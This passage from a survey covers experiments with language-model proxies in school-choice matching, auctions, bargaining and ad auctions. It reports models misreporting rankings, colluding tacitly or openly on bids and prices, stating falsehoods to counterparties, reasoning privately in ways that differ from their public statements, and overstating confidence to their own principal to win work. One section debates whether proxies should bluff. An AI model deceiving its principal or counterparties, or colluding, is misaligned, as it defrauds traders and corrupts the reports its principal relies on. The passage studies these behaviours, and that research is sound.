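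| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | 65–70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 87–96% in one study |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Lower than under deferred acceptance |

The best human comparison comes from Cerrone and colleagues, who ran their experiments with 970 people. Hoshino and colleagues took three of their own profiles from this study, as well as the instructions for both versions of deferred acceptance. In the two profiles used to calculate the models' averages, people were truthful about 55% of the time under standard deferred acceptance, and 70% and 64% of the time under the adjusted version. The models showed the opposite pattern, as theory predicts, because only the standard version is strategy-proof. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may default to honesty when a rule is too complicated to manipulate.

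The conditions differed for people and models. People ranked the schools 20 times for money, and in one of the markets their truthfulness started high and fell over the first few rounds. The models ranked only once. People in the two profiles could also refuse to let the adjusted mechanism delete schools from their lists, but the models couldn't. In a different profile, making the deletions compulsory reduced human truthfulness from 71% to 62%.

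The models may also have been given the wrong rules for deferred acceptance. The example prompt in the paper's appendix includes the deletion step that belongs only to the adjusted version. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, because the models behaved differently under the two mechanisms in almost every setting, which would be surprising if they had read the same rules. If the models did see that prompt, the 95% figure doesn't describe ordinary deferred acceptance.

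Human truthfulness also varies widely between experiments. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports rates under deferred acceptance from 16% to over 90% in earlier work. In the paper's own experiment, 324 parents each ranked seven schools once, with £55 for getting the top one. Under deferred acceptance, 26% were truthful, although 88% of all participants passed a quiz on the rules. The models' 95% is higher than almost all of these figures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which people they are compared with.

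An inaccurate ranking often does no harm under deferred acceptance. Freer and colleagues found that false rankings never helped there and rarely changed anyone's place, just as none of Ben's six rankings changes his. Judging a proxy by its share of exactly truthful lists therefore overstates how much its errors harm the principal.

### Truthfulness without strategy-proofness

Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, meaning that participants can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance isn't. Models that simply followed their incentives would therefore have been more truthful under top trading cycles. GPT-5.2 generally was, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally more truthful under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, so using a strategy-proof mechanism didn't guarantee that a proxy would be honest.

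Complexity is one plausible reason. The models were almost perfectly truthful under random serial dictatorship, whose rules fit in a sentence or two, and less truthful when they had to follow loops of students and schools. Truthfulness was also about four percentage points lower in the job market than in the school and nursery settings, although only the labels had changed. An earlier version of *Engineering Simplicity* found that older models often misreported under standard deferred acceptance but were almost perfectly truthful when they made their choices one step at a time.

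High truthfulness doesn't prove understanding either, since copying out the list is the obvious thing to do. Kitadai and Nishino (2026) designed a trial to distinguish understanding from default honesty in people, described in *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* Half of the participants face ordinary deferred acceptance, and the others face a reversed version in which the best strategy is to submit one's true ranking in reverse order. Someone who is honest only by default would do well in the first and badly in the second. The same test would be useful for models.

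The models misreported much more often under Boston, which shows that they weren't just copying. Some also mentioned the names of mechanisms and their best strategies in their written reasoning, although the instructions contained neither. They had presumably learned these from economics texts. This knowledge may help with a well-known procedure like deferred acceptance, but it would help less with a rule that nobody has written about.

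### When a false ranking pays

Under the Boston mechanism, the models' misreports often succeeded. One applicant who frequently misreported had the same first choice as a rival with higher priority. If everyone is honest, this applicant loses their first choice to the rival, and only their last choice is left by the later rounds. They can get their fourth choice instead by ranking it first. The gain is small, but finding it requires comparing the other applicants' rankings with the priorities at each place.

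People don't always misreport their preferences when they could gain by it. In *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023), participants ranked real goods, including a mug and a pen, and 79% put their true favourite first under Boston, compared with 78% under random serial dictatorship. A school district that let proxies submit rankings instead of parents could therefore see more false rankings under Boston than its experience with parents suggests.

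Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the models' misreports often left them worse off. A profitable lie under this mechanism can work very indirectly. In one of the profiles, an applicant who reports honestly gets their third choice, but can get their second by swapping their third and last choices. The applicant then displaces a rival from the last-choice place, and that rival displaces someone else from the applicant's second choice. Because this other person kept others out of that place but then lost it, the mechanism deletes the place from that person's list. When the procedure runs again, the applicant gets their second choice.

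Few applicants could gain by lying. Cerrone and colleagues identify one out of five in the first profile and two out of five in the second, assuming that the others are honest. Proxies that lied only when it helped would have been truthful 80% of the time in the first profile and 60% in the second. The models averaged 87%, so they were more honest than a perfect strategist would have been, and some of their lies were strategically poor. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these models had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately.

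People who reason well may make a similar mistake. Freer and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful under every mechanism. They did slightly better than others under deferred acceptance but worse under the adjusted version, although the strength of this evidence varied with how the researchers measured ability.

Hoshino and colleagues measured whether lying helped by comparing each applicant's place with the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. This mixes the effect of an applicant's own lie with the effects of other people's. In the three-student example, suppose Ben lies under Boston by ranking Hill first. If Cara stays honest, she ends up at Lake, her last choice. If she also lies, by ranking Park first, she gets Park. Her lie helped her, but the paper's comparison would count it as a failure because she would have got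 Hill if everyone had been honest. A better test would change one proxy's ranking and hold the others fixed.

### Negotiating without a mechanism

Hoshino and colleagues also had proxies arrange matches by talking to each other. Models now played both sides, such as job seekers and companies. In each of up to 30 rounds, an applicant could send a message or formally apply, and the other side replied. In one version a computer paired the two sides at random each round, and in the other the applicants chose whom to contact.

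In every combination of model, setting and profile, at most 60% of the matches from random pairing were stable, and at most 46% were efficient for the applicants. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every combination, and random serial dictatorship produced efficient ones at least 99% of the time.

Negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to contact. In most combinations, matches were still stable or efficient less than 70% of the time, but a few combinations produced stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials. In one profile, GPT-5.2's negotiated matches were efficient 88% of the time on average. This was at least as often as under top trading cycles or the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where misreports had lowered efficiency.

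Part of the mechanisms' advantage may come from the rules of the negotiation. An accepted application was final, so a company couldn't hold one candidate while waiting for a better one. Deferred acceptance is stable because it lets companies do this. The proxies also had instructions to consider compromising when a partner was low on their list. Negotiators who could make provisional agreements might do better.

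Other kinds of decentralised market also look more promising. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulated a Chinese marriage market in which model agents evaluated only the people they met and learned from experience who was likely to accept them. The matches balanced welfare and stability well compared with those of classical and decentralised alternatives. The agents did not need a complete ranking in advance, whereas every applicant in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment received one.

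### Hidden preferences and larger markets

Hoshino and colleagues showed the proxies everyone's preferences because this makes strategic lying easiest, so it is a demanding test of honesty. Real applicants rarely have this information. They don't need it under a strategy-proof mechanism, but under the Boston mechanism a lie based on a wrong guess can leave an applicant much worse off. Suppose Ben ranks Hill first without knowing that Ana now prefers Hill to Park. Ana gets Hill, Cara beats him to Park in the second round, and he goes to Lake. If he had been honest, he would have been the only first-round applicant to Park, his true first choice, and would have got in.

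The experiment therefore doesn't show how often proxies would lie when they have to guess, or how good their guesses would be. Freer and colleagues gave parents information closer to what families usually have, including their own priority at each school and how many others liked it best. A test like this would also suit models, because nobody has to see a full set of rankings.

Each place in the experiment also took only one applicant, while real schools admit many. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) asked open models to work out matches in which each school could take several students. Even models trained to reason had difficulty producing stable matches. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested seven models and found that the advanced reasoning models generally understood ranked preferences well, but all seven struggled to produce stable matches in the hardest cases. Newer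 models may do much better, and a proxy doesn't have to compute the whole match to report a ranking honestly. But it does have to predict the match to know whether a lie would help, so larger markets could lead to fewer lies or to more lies based on wrong predictions.

Finally, only the applicants submitted rankings to the mechanisms. In a job market, employers would have proxies too, and no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides. For example, suppose two workers prefer different firms, and each firm prefers the worker who prefers the other firm. Deferred acceptance gives both workers their first choice and both firms their second. But if one firm falsely lists its applicant as unacceptable, that worker applies to the other firm, which accepts them and drops its own applicant. The dropped worker then applies to the firm that lied, which gets its first choice.

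## Misreporting on purpose in bidding and bargaining

Researchers use the word "deception" both for a pupil submitting a false ranking to the Boston mechanism, which is a fixed procedure, and for a negotiator sending a false message to another trader, who may believe it and act on it. They also use it for several other things proxies do to get a better price, so a figure for how often models deceive can cover very different behaviour.

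### Four acts that go by one name

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. To get a low price, the buyer's proxy could shade its bid by offering $1.20, or refuse to say how much the buyer would pay. It could falsely claim that a nearby shop charges $1.10. If there are several buyers, their proxies could also agree not to offer more than $1.05.

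| Act | Effect on the principal | Effect on the other trader | Effect on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | Helps if the rules reward it, costs money if they don't | Gets a worse price but no false information | None where the rules expect it |
| Silence about a limit | Usually helps | Has to guess | None in ordinary bargaining |
| Stating a falsehood | May win a better price or lose the deal | Betrayed if they rely on it | Makes messages less informative |
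| Coordinating with rivals | Helps while the rivals keep to it | The seller loses money | Removes the competition that sets the price |

Shading, or bidding below one's true value, misleads nobody in a first-price auction because everyone expects it. In a second-price auction it mainly harms the principal, who can lose an item that would have sold for less than it was worth to them. GPT-4o tended to shade in second-price auctions, bidding about 85% of value.

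A seller can keep their lowest price private without betraying the buyer, who can bargain well without knowing it, but silence about a used car's faults is a betrayal because the buyer needs to know them to judge the car. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a car-sales test in which a seller can deceive by misstating facts, omitting them or playing them down, and a separate test of false claims about outside offers. The models were not instructed to deceive in either test.

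Coordination is the hardest of the four to detect because each low bid would look normal by itself. The harm is visible only when someone looks at the bidders together.

### Low bids from two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether bidders would keep their bids low without communicating. In March 2024, they had two copies of GPT-4 (June 2023 version) bid against each other in repeated first-price auctions. Each run had 300 rounds, and the item was worth the same amount to both bidders in every round. After each round, a bidder learned whether it had won and what the lowest winning bid would have been. It could also read its results from the last 100 rounds and notes it had written to itself.

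Two bidders with the same fixed value have little reason to bid below it in a single auction. If the item is worth 10 and both bid 7, each wins half the time and earns 1.50 on average. A bidder who raises the bid to 7.01 wins every time and earns 2.99. Slightly outbidding the other is similarly profitable at almost any price below 10, so in equilibrium both bid about 10 and earn almost nothing. Bids of 7 can last only if both bidders keep passing up the extra profit.

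The researchers wrote two instructions telling the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The instructions differed in one clause. In one, the researchers added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the bidder wins, and in the other, that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true of any first-price auction, and neither mentions the rival.

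Over 12 runs with each instruction, bidders reminded about lower payments earned an average of 0.115v each, where v is the item's value, and those reminded about winning earned 0.006v. The bidders' profits and the seller's revenue add up to v, so the seller received about 77% of the item's value when bidders were reminded about lower payments and 99% when they were reminded about winning. A principal could cause this difference unintentionally by telling a proxy not to overpay.

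GPT-4 may have bid low because the instruction suggested it, or out of a habit like GPT-4o's, rather than to coordinate. Fish and colleagues have better evidence about motives from a companion experiment where the models set prices for competing firms. When they replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set higher prices. They repeated the pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Prices averaged 1.79, between the competitive level of 1.47 and the monopoly level of 1.92.

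Later studies found coordination in other kinds of auction. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models bid in repeated Dutch auctions, where a platform posts a payout that changes until someone accepts it. Small groups obtained payouts above the competitive level without communicating, but bidding became competitive as the number of bidders grew. In the simulated market in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers with a chat channel and instructions to maximise profit openly agreed on minimum prices. One proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

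Coordination can also break down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pricing agents colluded less when they differed from each other, for example in model size. Simply telling the agents not to collude lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the level that ordinary competition would produce. This protects customers, but principals lose profits that no competition rule requires them to give up.

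### When models label their own tactics

*Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 study of art auctions, reports deceptive behaviour in 44% of competitive interactions. The study tested several leading models under four conditions, without instructing them to deceive. The models labelled their own tactics with terms such as "false disinterest" and "strategic misdirection", and their private reasoning differed from their public statements.

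"False disinterest" could describe two of the four acts: staying silent during the early bids, and telling the room that the painting is dull. Only the second is a false statement, so a single rate that combines them is a poor measure of how often anyone was misled.

The disinterest might also have been real. The study found that models recognised masterpieces by sight but assigned them minimal value when they had no provenance records. In a separate experiment, described in the blog post *Can LLMs See Art*, GPT-5.4 valued Modigliani's *Nu couché* at $8,000 when shown only an image of it. With the title, artist, year and a short description, its valuation was $165 million, close to the $170.4 million the painting had sold for. If a model values a painting at $8,000, it isn't feigning disinterest when it declines to bid $1 million. Induced values would avoid this ambiguity.

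The words a model uses to describe its play are weak evidence of intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which a model playing a stock trader acted on an insider tip. The paper argues that this doesn't show the model came up with an aim to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role and the goal, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The same doubt applies to a model that plays an art bidder and then describes its play in the language of auction tactics. The model's intent matters less to the seller, who loses the same amount of money either way.

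A gap between a model's private reasoning and its public statements is better evidence of deliberate misreporting, because it suggests that the model intended one thing and said another. *When Agents Lie* reports that when models broke their public announcements in repeated games, their private plans had usually already stated the change. In the games with the most deception, this happened more than 90% of the time. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so the rate in one setting doesn't predict the rate in another.

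A bidder's private and public reasoning also differ when it just keeps quiet. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception, the agents withheld information without sending a deceptive message. The 44% figure is therefore best read as how often models' play fitted their own descriptions of deception, which is a much looser standard than lying.

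Checking statements against known facts is more reliable. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, pitch for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the pitches, and an auditor, who also saw the profiles. When the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single pitches contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model, and pitches averaged three or more false claims. The exact rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, although the researchers report that it agreed closely with human annotators.

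### Bargaining when one side knows more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues distinguished silence from lying in negotiations over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each submitted an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint. Each of five models negotiated with a copy of itself 80 times under each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from.

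GPT-5.2 then rated the honesty of the better-informed side from 0 to 4: 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading but technically true claim, 2 for withholding information, 3 for being open while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 for helping the other side at one's own expense.

The table shows results when only one side knew both limits. The share is the fraction of the gap between the limits that the informed side kept, with failed deals counted as zero.

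| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

The informed side was consistently less honest than a negotiator who kept quiet. Outright lies were rare by GPT-5.2's ratings, but in one negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave more scores of 0, which marks an outright lie, but ranked the experiments in almost the same order. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the boundary between misleading and lying, which depends on the judge.

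The informed side did not benefit from misleading the other side. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the side with more information will take most of the gains, but in these negotiations it always got less than half. The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, so its ignorance had the same effect as a tough bargaining position. The informed side made milder opening offers and conceded more. Removing the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations halved the uninformed buyer's advantage, so the informed seller did better when it had no chance to mislead.

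The experiment's design may have contributed to this. The ranges never overlapped, so a profitable deal always existed. An uninformed negotiator could therefore demand a lot with little risk of facing someone who couldn't afford to trade. Each model also negotiated only with copies of itself, and a less accommodating opponent might have used the information better.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and trained sellers by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although the reward included no term for deception. With one method, trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. Without messages, the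 buyers' gain almost disappeared, which suggests it came from what they wrote. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers.

### Sellers who know the quality of their goods

A seller who states their lowest price is making a claim about themselves, whereas a claim about the goods concerns what the buyer will get, and a buyer who believes a false one can lose money on the purchase.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace in which GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. Sellers choose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. The platform fixes the prices. A seller earns $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product. If a low-quality product is sold honestly, the seller and buyer each gain $1. If it is advertised as high-quality,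 the seller earns $6 and the buyer loses $4. The lie therefore moves $5 from the buyer to the seller without changing their combined gain.

In one version of the market, only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit called a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A warranted lie earned the seller $6 if it went unchallenged and lost $2 if a buyer challenged it successfully. Lying therefore earned less on average than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of warranted lies.

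| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misdescribed goods fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and honest trade grew enough that sellers as a group earned more. Warrants were optional, so a seller could still lie without one.

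The amount of cheating varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 around the 45.8 average. In further tests, where sellers could message each other and received messages about financial pressure, misdescribed sales with ratings alone fell to between 7 and 10. Warrants helped little when the financial messages described a price war. There were 8.0 misdescribed sales with warrants and 9.8 without.

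Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans, and every seller described a plan to exploit the final round, when a bad rating no longer matters. These answers call for the same caution as the art bidders' labels, because asking about a loophole can suggest using it.

### Overstating confidence to win work

In the experiments so far, the people misled were on the other side of a deal. A proxy whose goal is to get more work also has a reason to mislead its own principal.

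In *The Confidence Game* (October 2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti study an agent that reports its confidence in a task before a user decides whether to delegate it. The user pays the agent a fee of 0.10 for each delegated task, even if the agent fails. A completed task is worth 1.00 to the user, who could also do it personally with effort worth 0.50, for a net gain of 0.50. The agent has an 85% chance of succeeding at an easy task and a 15% chance at a hard one, so after the fee, delegating gains the user an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. If the agent overstates its confidence to win a hard task, the user is therefore 0.45 worse off on average than if they had done it themselves.

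Reputation doesn't fully prevent deliberate misreporting. If the user believed that every agent was honest, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by lying. In the two-round version of the game, the researchers prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium under their assumptions.

They then gave the agent's role to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and told it the true chance of success each time, so wrong reports couldn't come from misjudging its own ability. Over about 4,000 responses, it claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. A user who understood the agent's reporting habits would recover less than a third of that loss, because a confident report could now mean either an easy task or a hard one.

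The prompt strongly encouraged this behaviour by telling the model to maximise its own payoff, calling it "STRATEGIC" and explaining that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The 56% therefore measures how far the model bluffs when its assigned role allows it, and an ordinary assistant might bluff much less.

The same incentives distorted reports on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy was 73%, and the game doubled the gap between them. When the model reported confidence of at least 0.90, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% within it.

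### Whether a proxy should bluff for its principal

The case for bluffing starts with a negotiator's loyalty to its principal, who uses it to get good terms. Experienced traders also don't take "that's my final offer" literally. If the rice seller's proxy truthfully reveals its $1.00 limit, the buyer can offer $1.01 and keep nearly all the gains from the trade. A principal with an honest proxy could lose money to everyone who uses a less honest one. Better market rules can't entirely remove the temptation to bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, when both sides have private limits, no voluntary mechanism that makes honesty the best choice can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

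But an agent's loyalty to its principal mostly justifies keeping the principal's limit private and shading its offers. The seller's proxy can refuse to state its limit and ask for $1.80 without saying anything false. Inventing a rival offer is lying, and the proxy can keep the limit private without doing that.

The evidence that lying helps is mixed. Informed negotiators in the bargaining study misled their opponents and still got the smaller share. In Ying and colleagues' single pitches, models told more falsehoods when explicitly allowed to deceive, but none won more than 12% of contracts with or without that permission. But after one round of reflection on a past session, Qwen3-Max's success rate rose from 12% to 56% where deception was allowed, and its pitches contained more false claims. Reflection may have improved the pitches in other ways too, but this result and the trained buyers'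 gains make the claim that bluffing doesn't work a poor long-term argument for honesty.

Harm to other people is a better argument against misreporting. A buyer who believes a false description can end up worse off than if they hadn't traded. Bluffing about limits can also prevent deals. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both sides for profit, it closed fewer deals against itself, and the total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. Each principal may want a proxy that bluffs, even though all of them would do better if no proxy bluffed.

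People may also have to answer for lies they never asked their agents to tell. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, on companies whose software sets prices: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was speaking about competition law, but a customer who relied on an agent's false statement could reasonably object to the same excuse. People who delegate may also lose the chance to decide which lies are worth the risk, because they may not learn about a lie until the other side objects.

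It is also unclear whether a proxy can learn to deceive counterparties and remain honest with its principal. The bargaining study found that training for profit made a model less honest with the other trader, but did not test what the model would tell its principal. The confidence study shows that a proxy rewarded for winning work has a reason to mislead its principal too. Until someone tests both kinds of honesty in the same model, a principal who wants a proxy to bluff risks receiving false reports from it.

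## Auctions in which models bid to shape a shared text

In the auctions described so far, the items existed before anyone bid. When a chatbot answers a question about holidays in Hawaii, an airline and a hotel might each pay to influence what it writes. The chatbot writes the answer after they bid, and both get the same answer.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) proposed the token auction for this situation in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. In the token auction, each party's own language model supplies these probabilities, and the party submits a single number as its bid. The auctioneer combines the parties' probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

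### What a higher bid buys

The simplest way to combine the distributions is to average them, weighted by the bids. Suppose the next word can only be "Fly" or "Stay". The airline wants "Fly" with probability 0.8 and "Stay" with 0.2, and bids 2. The resort wants the reverse, (0.2, 0.8), and bids 1. The probability of "Fly" is then (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/3 = 0.6, so the combined distribution is (0.6, 0.4).

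Auction theory usually starts from how much each outcome is worth to each bidder, but a language model only provides probabilities. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume very little about preferences. A party prefers one distribution to another if, for every token, the first distribution's probability is at least as close to the one the party wants as the second's, and both are on the same side of it. A party that wants (0.6, 0.4) therefore prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), but the rule does not rank (0.8, 0.2) against (0.5, 0.5).

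A rule for combining distributions is monotone if a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse distribution in this sense. The weighted average is monotone, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which also has a basis in how developers train models, is not. Suppose two parties want three tokens to have probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first token a probability of 0.56, although both parties wanted 0.5. A party that raises its bid from almost nothing to match the other's therefore moves that token's probability away from its own target.

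Monotonicity allows second-price style payments. The auctioneer draws a random number and works out which token that number would produce at each bid the resort could make, holding the airline's bid fixed. The resort pays nothing unless its bid changes the token from "Fly" to "Stay", in which case it pays the lowest bid that would have done so. In the example, "Stay" has a 20% chance if the resort bids nothing and a 40% chance if it bids 1, so a resort that bids 1 pays in 20% of draws. For a draw in the middle of that range, the lowest sufficient bid is 0.4.

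The expected payment for a bid of b is the integral of q(b) − q(x) over x from 0 to b, where q(x) is the chance of "Stay" when the resort bids x. For a bid of 1, the expected payment is 0.087.

### Reporting a false distribution

Dütting and colleagues treat only the bids as strategic and assume the auctioneer already knows each party's model. They argue that "it seems implausible that agents could meaningfully misreport" their distributions, because language models are so opaque.

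The two-word example shows why this assumption matters. If the resort reports (0, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.8) and still bids 1, the combined distribution becomes (0.53, 0.47), which is closer to what the resort really wants. With an honest report, the resort would have to bid 1.6 to get the same result.

The payments reduce the benefit of this lie but don't eliminate it. Dütting and colleagues put no money value on probabilities, but suppose each percentage point of "Stay" is worth 0.01 to the resort, up to the 80% it wants. The table shows the resort's expected profit compared with bidding nothing.

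| Resort's report | Bid | Chance of "Stay" | Expected payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 40% | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| False, (0, 1) | 1 | 47% | 0.115 | 0.151 |
| Honest, (0.2, 0.8) | 1.6 | 47% | 0.172 | 0.095 |

If the resort reports its distribution honestly, its best bid is 1, so the payment rule discourages it from exaggerating its bid. But the false distribution increases its profit by a third, because it buys a third more influence at the same average price, whereas a higher bid raises the price. If the resort bid more than 6, however, reporting (0, 1) would push "Stay" too far, above 80%.

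Lying precisely would be much harder over a whole advertisement, because each token affects all the later ones and the finished text is hard to predict. Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with a version of Google's Bard, giving it a different prompt for each advertiser, such as a request for a one-sentence ad for a flight with the fictitious Alpha Airlines. An advertiser who wrote its own prompt may not need precision, because it could exaggerate by asking the model to mention the brand at every opportunity.

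The demonstration had no strategic bidders. The researchers varied the bids themselves and looked at the resulting text. When the fictitious Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort had equal bids, the ads mentioned both. With two competing hotels, the weighted average sometimes mixed their names, producing "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", which were the names of neither hotel.

### Truthful bidding on whole replies

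Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that advertisers can easily manipulate the token auction if they can misreport their models. They also describe an advertiser that pays for most of a sentence recommending cheap flights to Hawaii, then loses the token that would have been its brand name.

Their alternative, MOSAIC, avoids this by having advertisers evaluate complete replies. The platform generates several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it. The platform then picks one at random, with better odds for replies that advertisers value more and for those its ordinary model would be more likely to write. A setting called τ controls the balance, and raising it keeps the reply closer to what the ordinary model would write.

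The standard way to make honesty optimal is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which chooses the best outcome and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. This doesn't work reliably here because there are far too many possible replies for the platform to find the best one. MOSAIC bases payments on the lottery over the candidates it actually generated, so honesty is optimal however few there are. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization*, a later proposal from 2026, instead uses an approximate optimum and limits how much advertisers can gain by lying.

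Suppose there are two candidate texts, and only one mentions an advertiser's brand. Without the advertiser, the two would be equally likely. The mention is worth 1 to the advertiser, and τ is 1. If the advertiser reports a value of v, the chance of the mention is e^v/(1 + e^v), and the advertiser pays v times that chance, minus ln((1 + e^v)/2).

| Reported value (true value 1) | Chance of a mention | Payment | Value minus payment |
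|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Exaggerating still gets the advertiser more mentions, but the extra mentions cost more than they are worth. The token auction charges correctly for a higher bid but does not check whether the reported distribution is truthful, while MOSAIC's payments depend on everything the advertiser reports about the candidates.

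The mechanism's truthfulness guarantee applies only after the candidate replies have been generated. To generate replies that advertisers might value, the platform gives its model a short description of each advertiser, written by that advertiser. Soumalias and colleagues say that these descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, such as "offering online music lessons". An advertiser that submitted a more persuasive description could influence the candidates before the guarantee applied.

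In 1,250 simulated two-advertiser auctions with Llama 2 7B, generating four candidate replies with these descriptions came closer to the theoretical ideal than generating 20 without them. The advertisers' values came from versions of the same model with advertising instructions, and the simulation was set up to report them truthfully. The experiments therefore tested reply quality and revenue, but not whether bidders would report their values truthfully.

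### Truthful bidding on every token

In *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) noted that token-by-token auctions could require a great deal of communication, because advertisers would send a distribution and a bid for every token. They suggested that advertisers bid once on a modified version of the answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) uses an auction for each segment, such as a sentence or paragraph, and sets a minimum price that excludes an ad unless it adds more value than the ordinary content it would replace.

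*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to single tokens with a mechanism in which each advertiser reports how much the rest of the answer would be worth to it after each possible next token. These values determine both which tokens the advertiser's model favours and how much influence it has, so the mechanism doesn't have to trust a separate distribution that the advertiser could exaggerate without penalty. When the answer is complete, one advertiser wins the placement and only that advertiser pays.

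An advertiser might still wait until the text favored it and then start misreporting its values. To prevent this, the platform records the value of the text so far and requires the next reported values to be consistent with it. Suppose the recorded value is 0.62 and the ordinary model considers two next tokens equally likely. With the equivalent of τ set to 1, the advertiser can report values of 1 and 0 for these tokens, because ln((1 + e)/2) is 0.62. It can't report 2 and 0, which would require a recorded value of 1.43. Liu and colleagues prove that, with this check and their payments, an advertiser that has been honest so far can never gain by starting to lie.

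However, advertisers generally couldn't calculate these values, so Liu and colleagues have the platform do it. A model trained on advertising data estimates what each advertiser would report and submits that estimate on the advertiser's behalf. The platform then runs the auction, collects the money and bids for every advertiser. The consistency check doesn't protect advertisers from the model's mistakes, because the reports are built to pass it even when the estimates are wrong.

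In simulations with Qwen3-14B on real search queries about workouts, holidays and cars, the mechanism earned more revenue than MOSAIC and six simpler methods, and its answers were at least as good. The researchers used another model to predict how much each advertiser would value an answer. The results therefore show how well the system served predicted preferences, which may differ from real advertisers' preferences.

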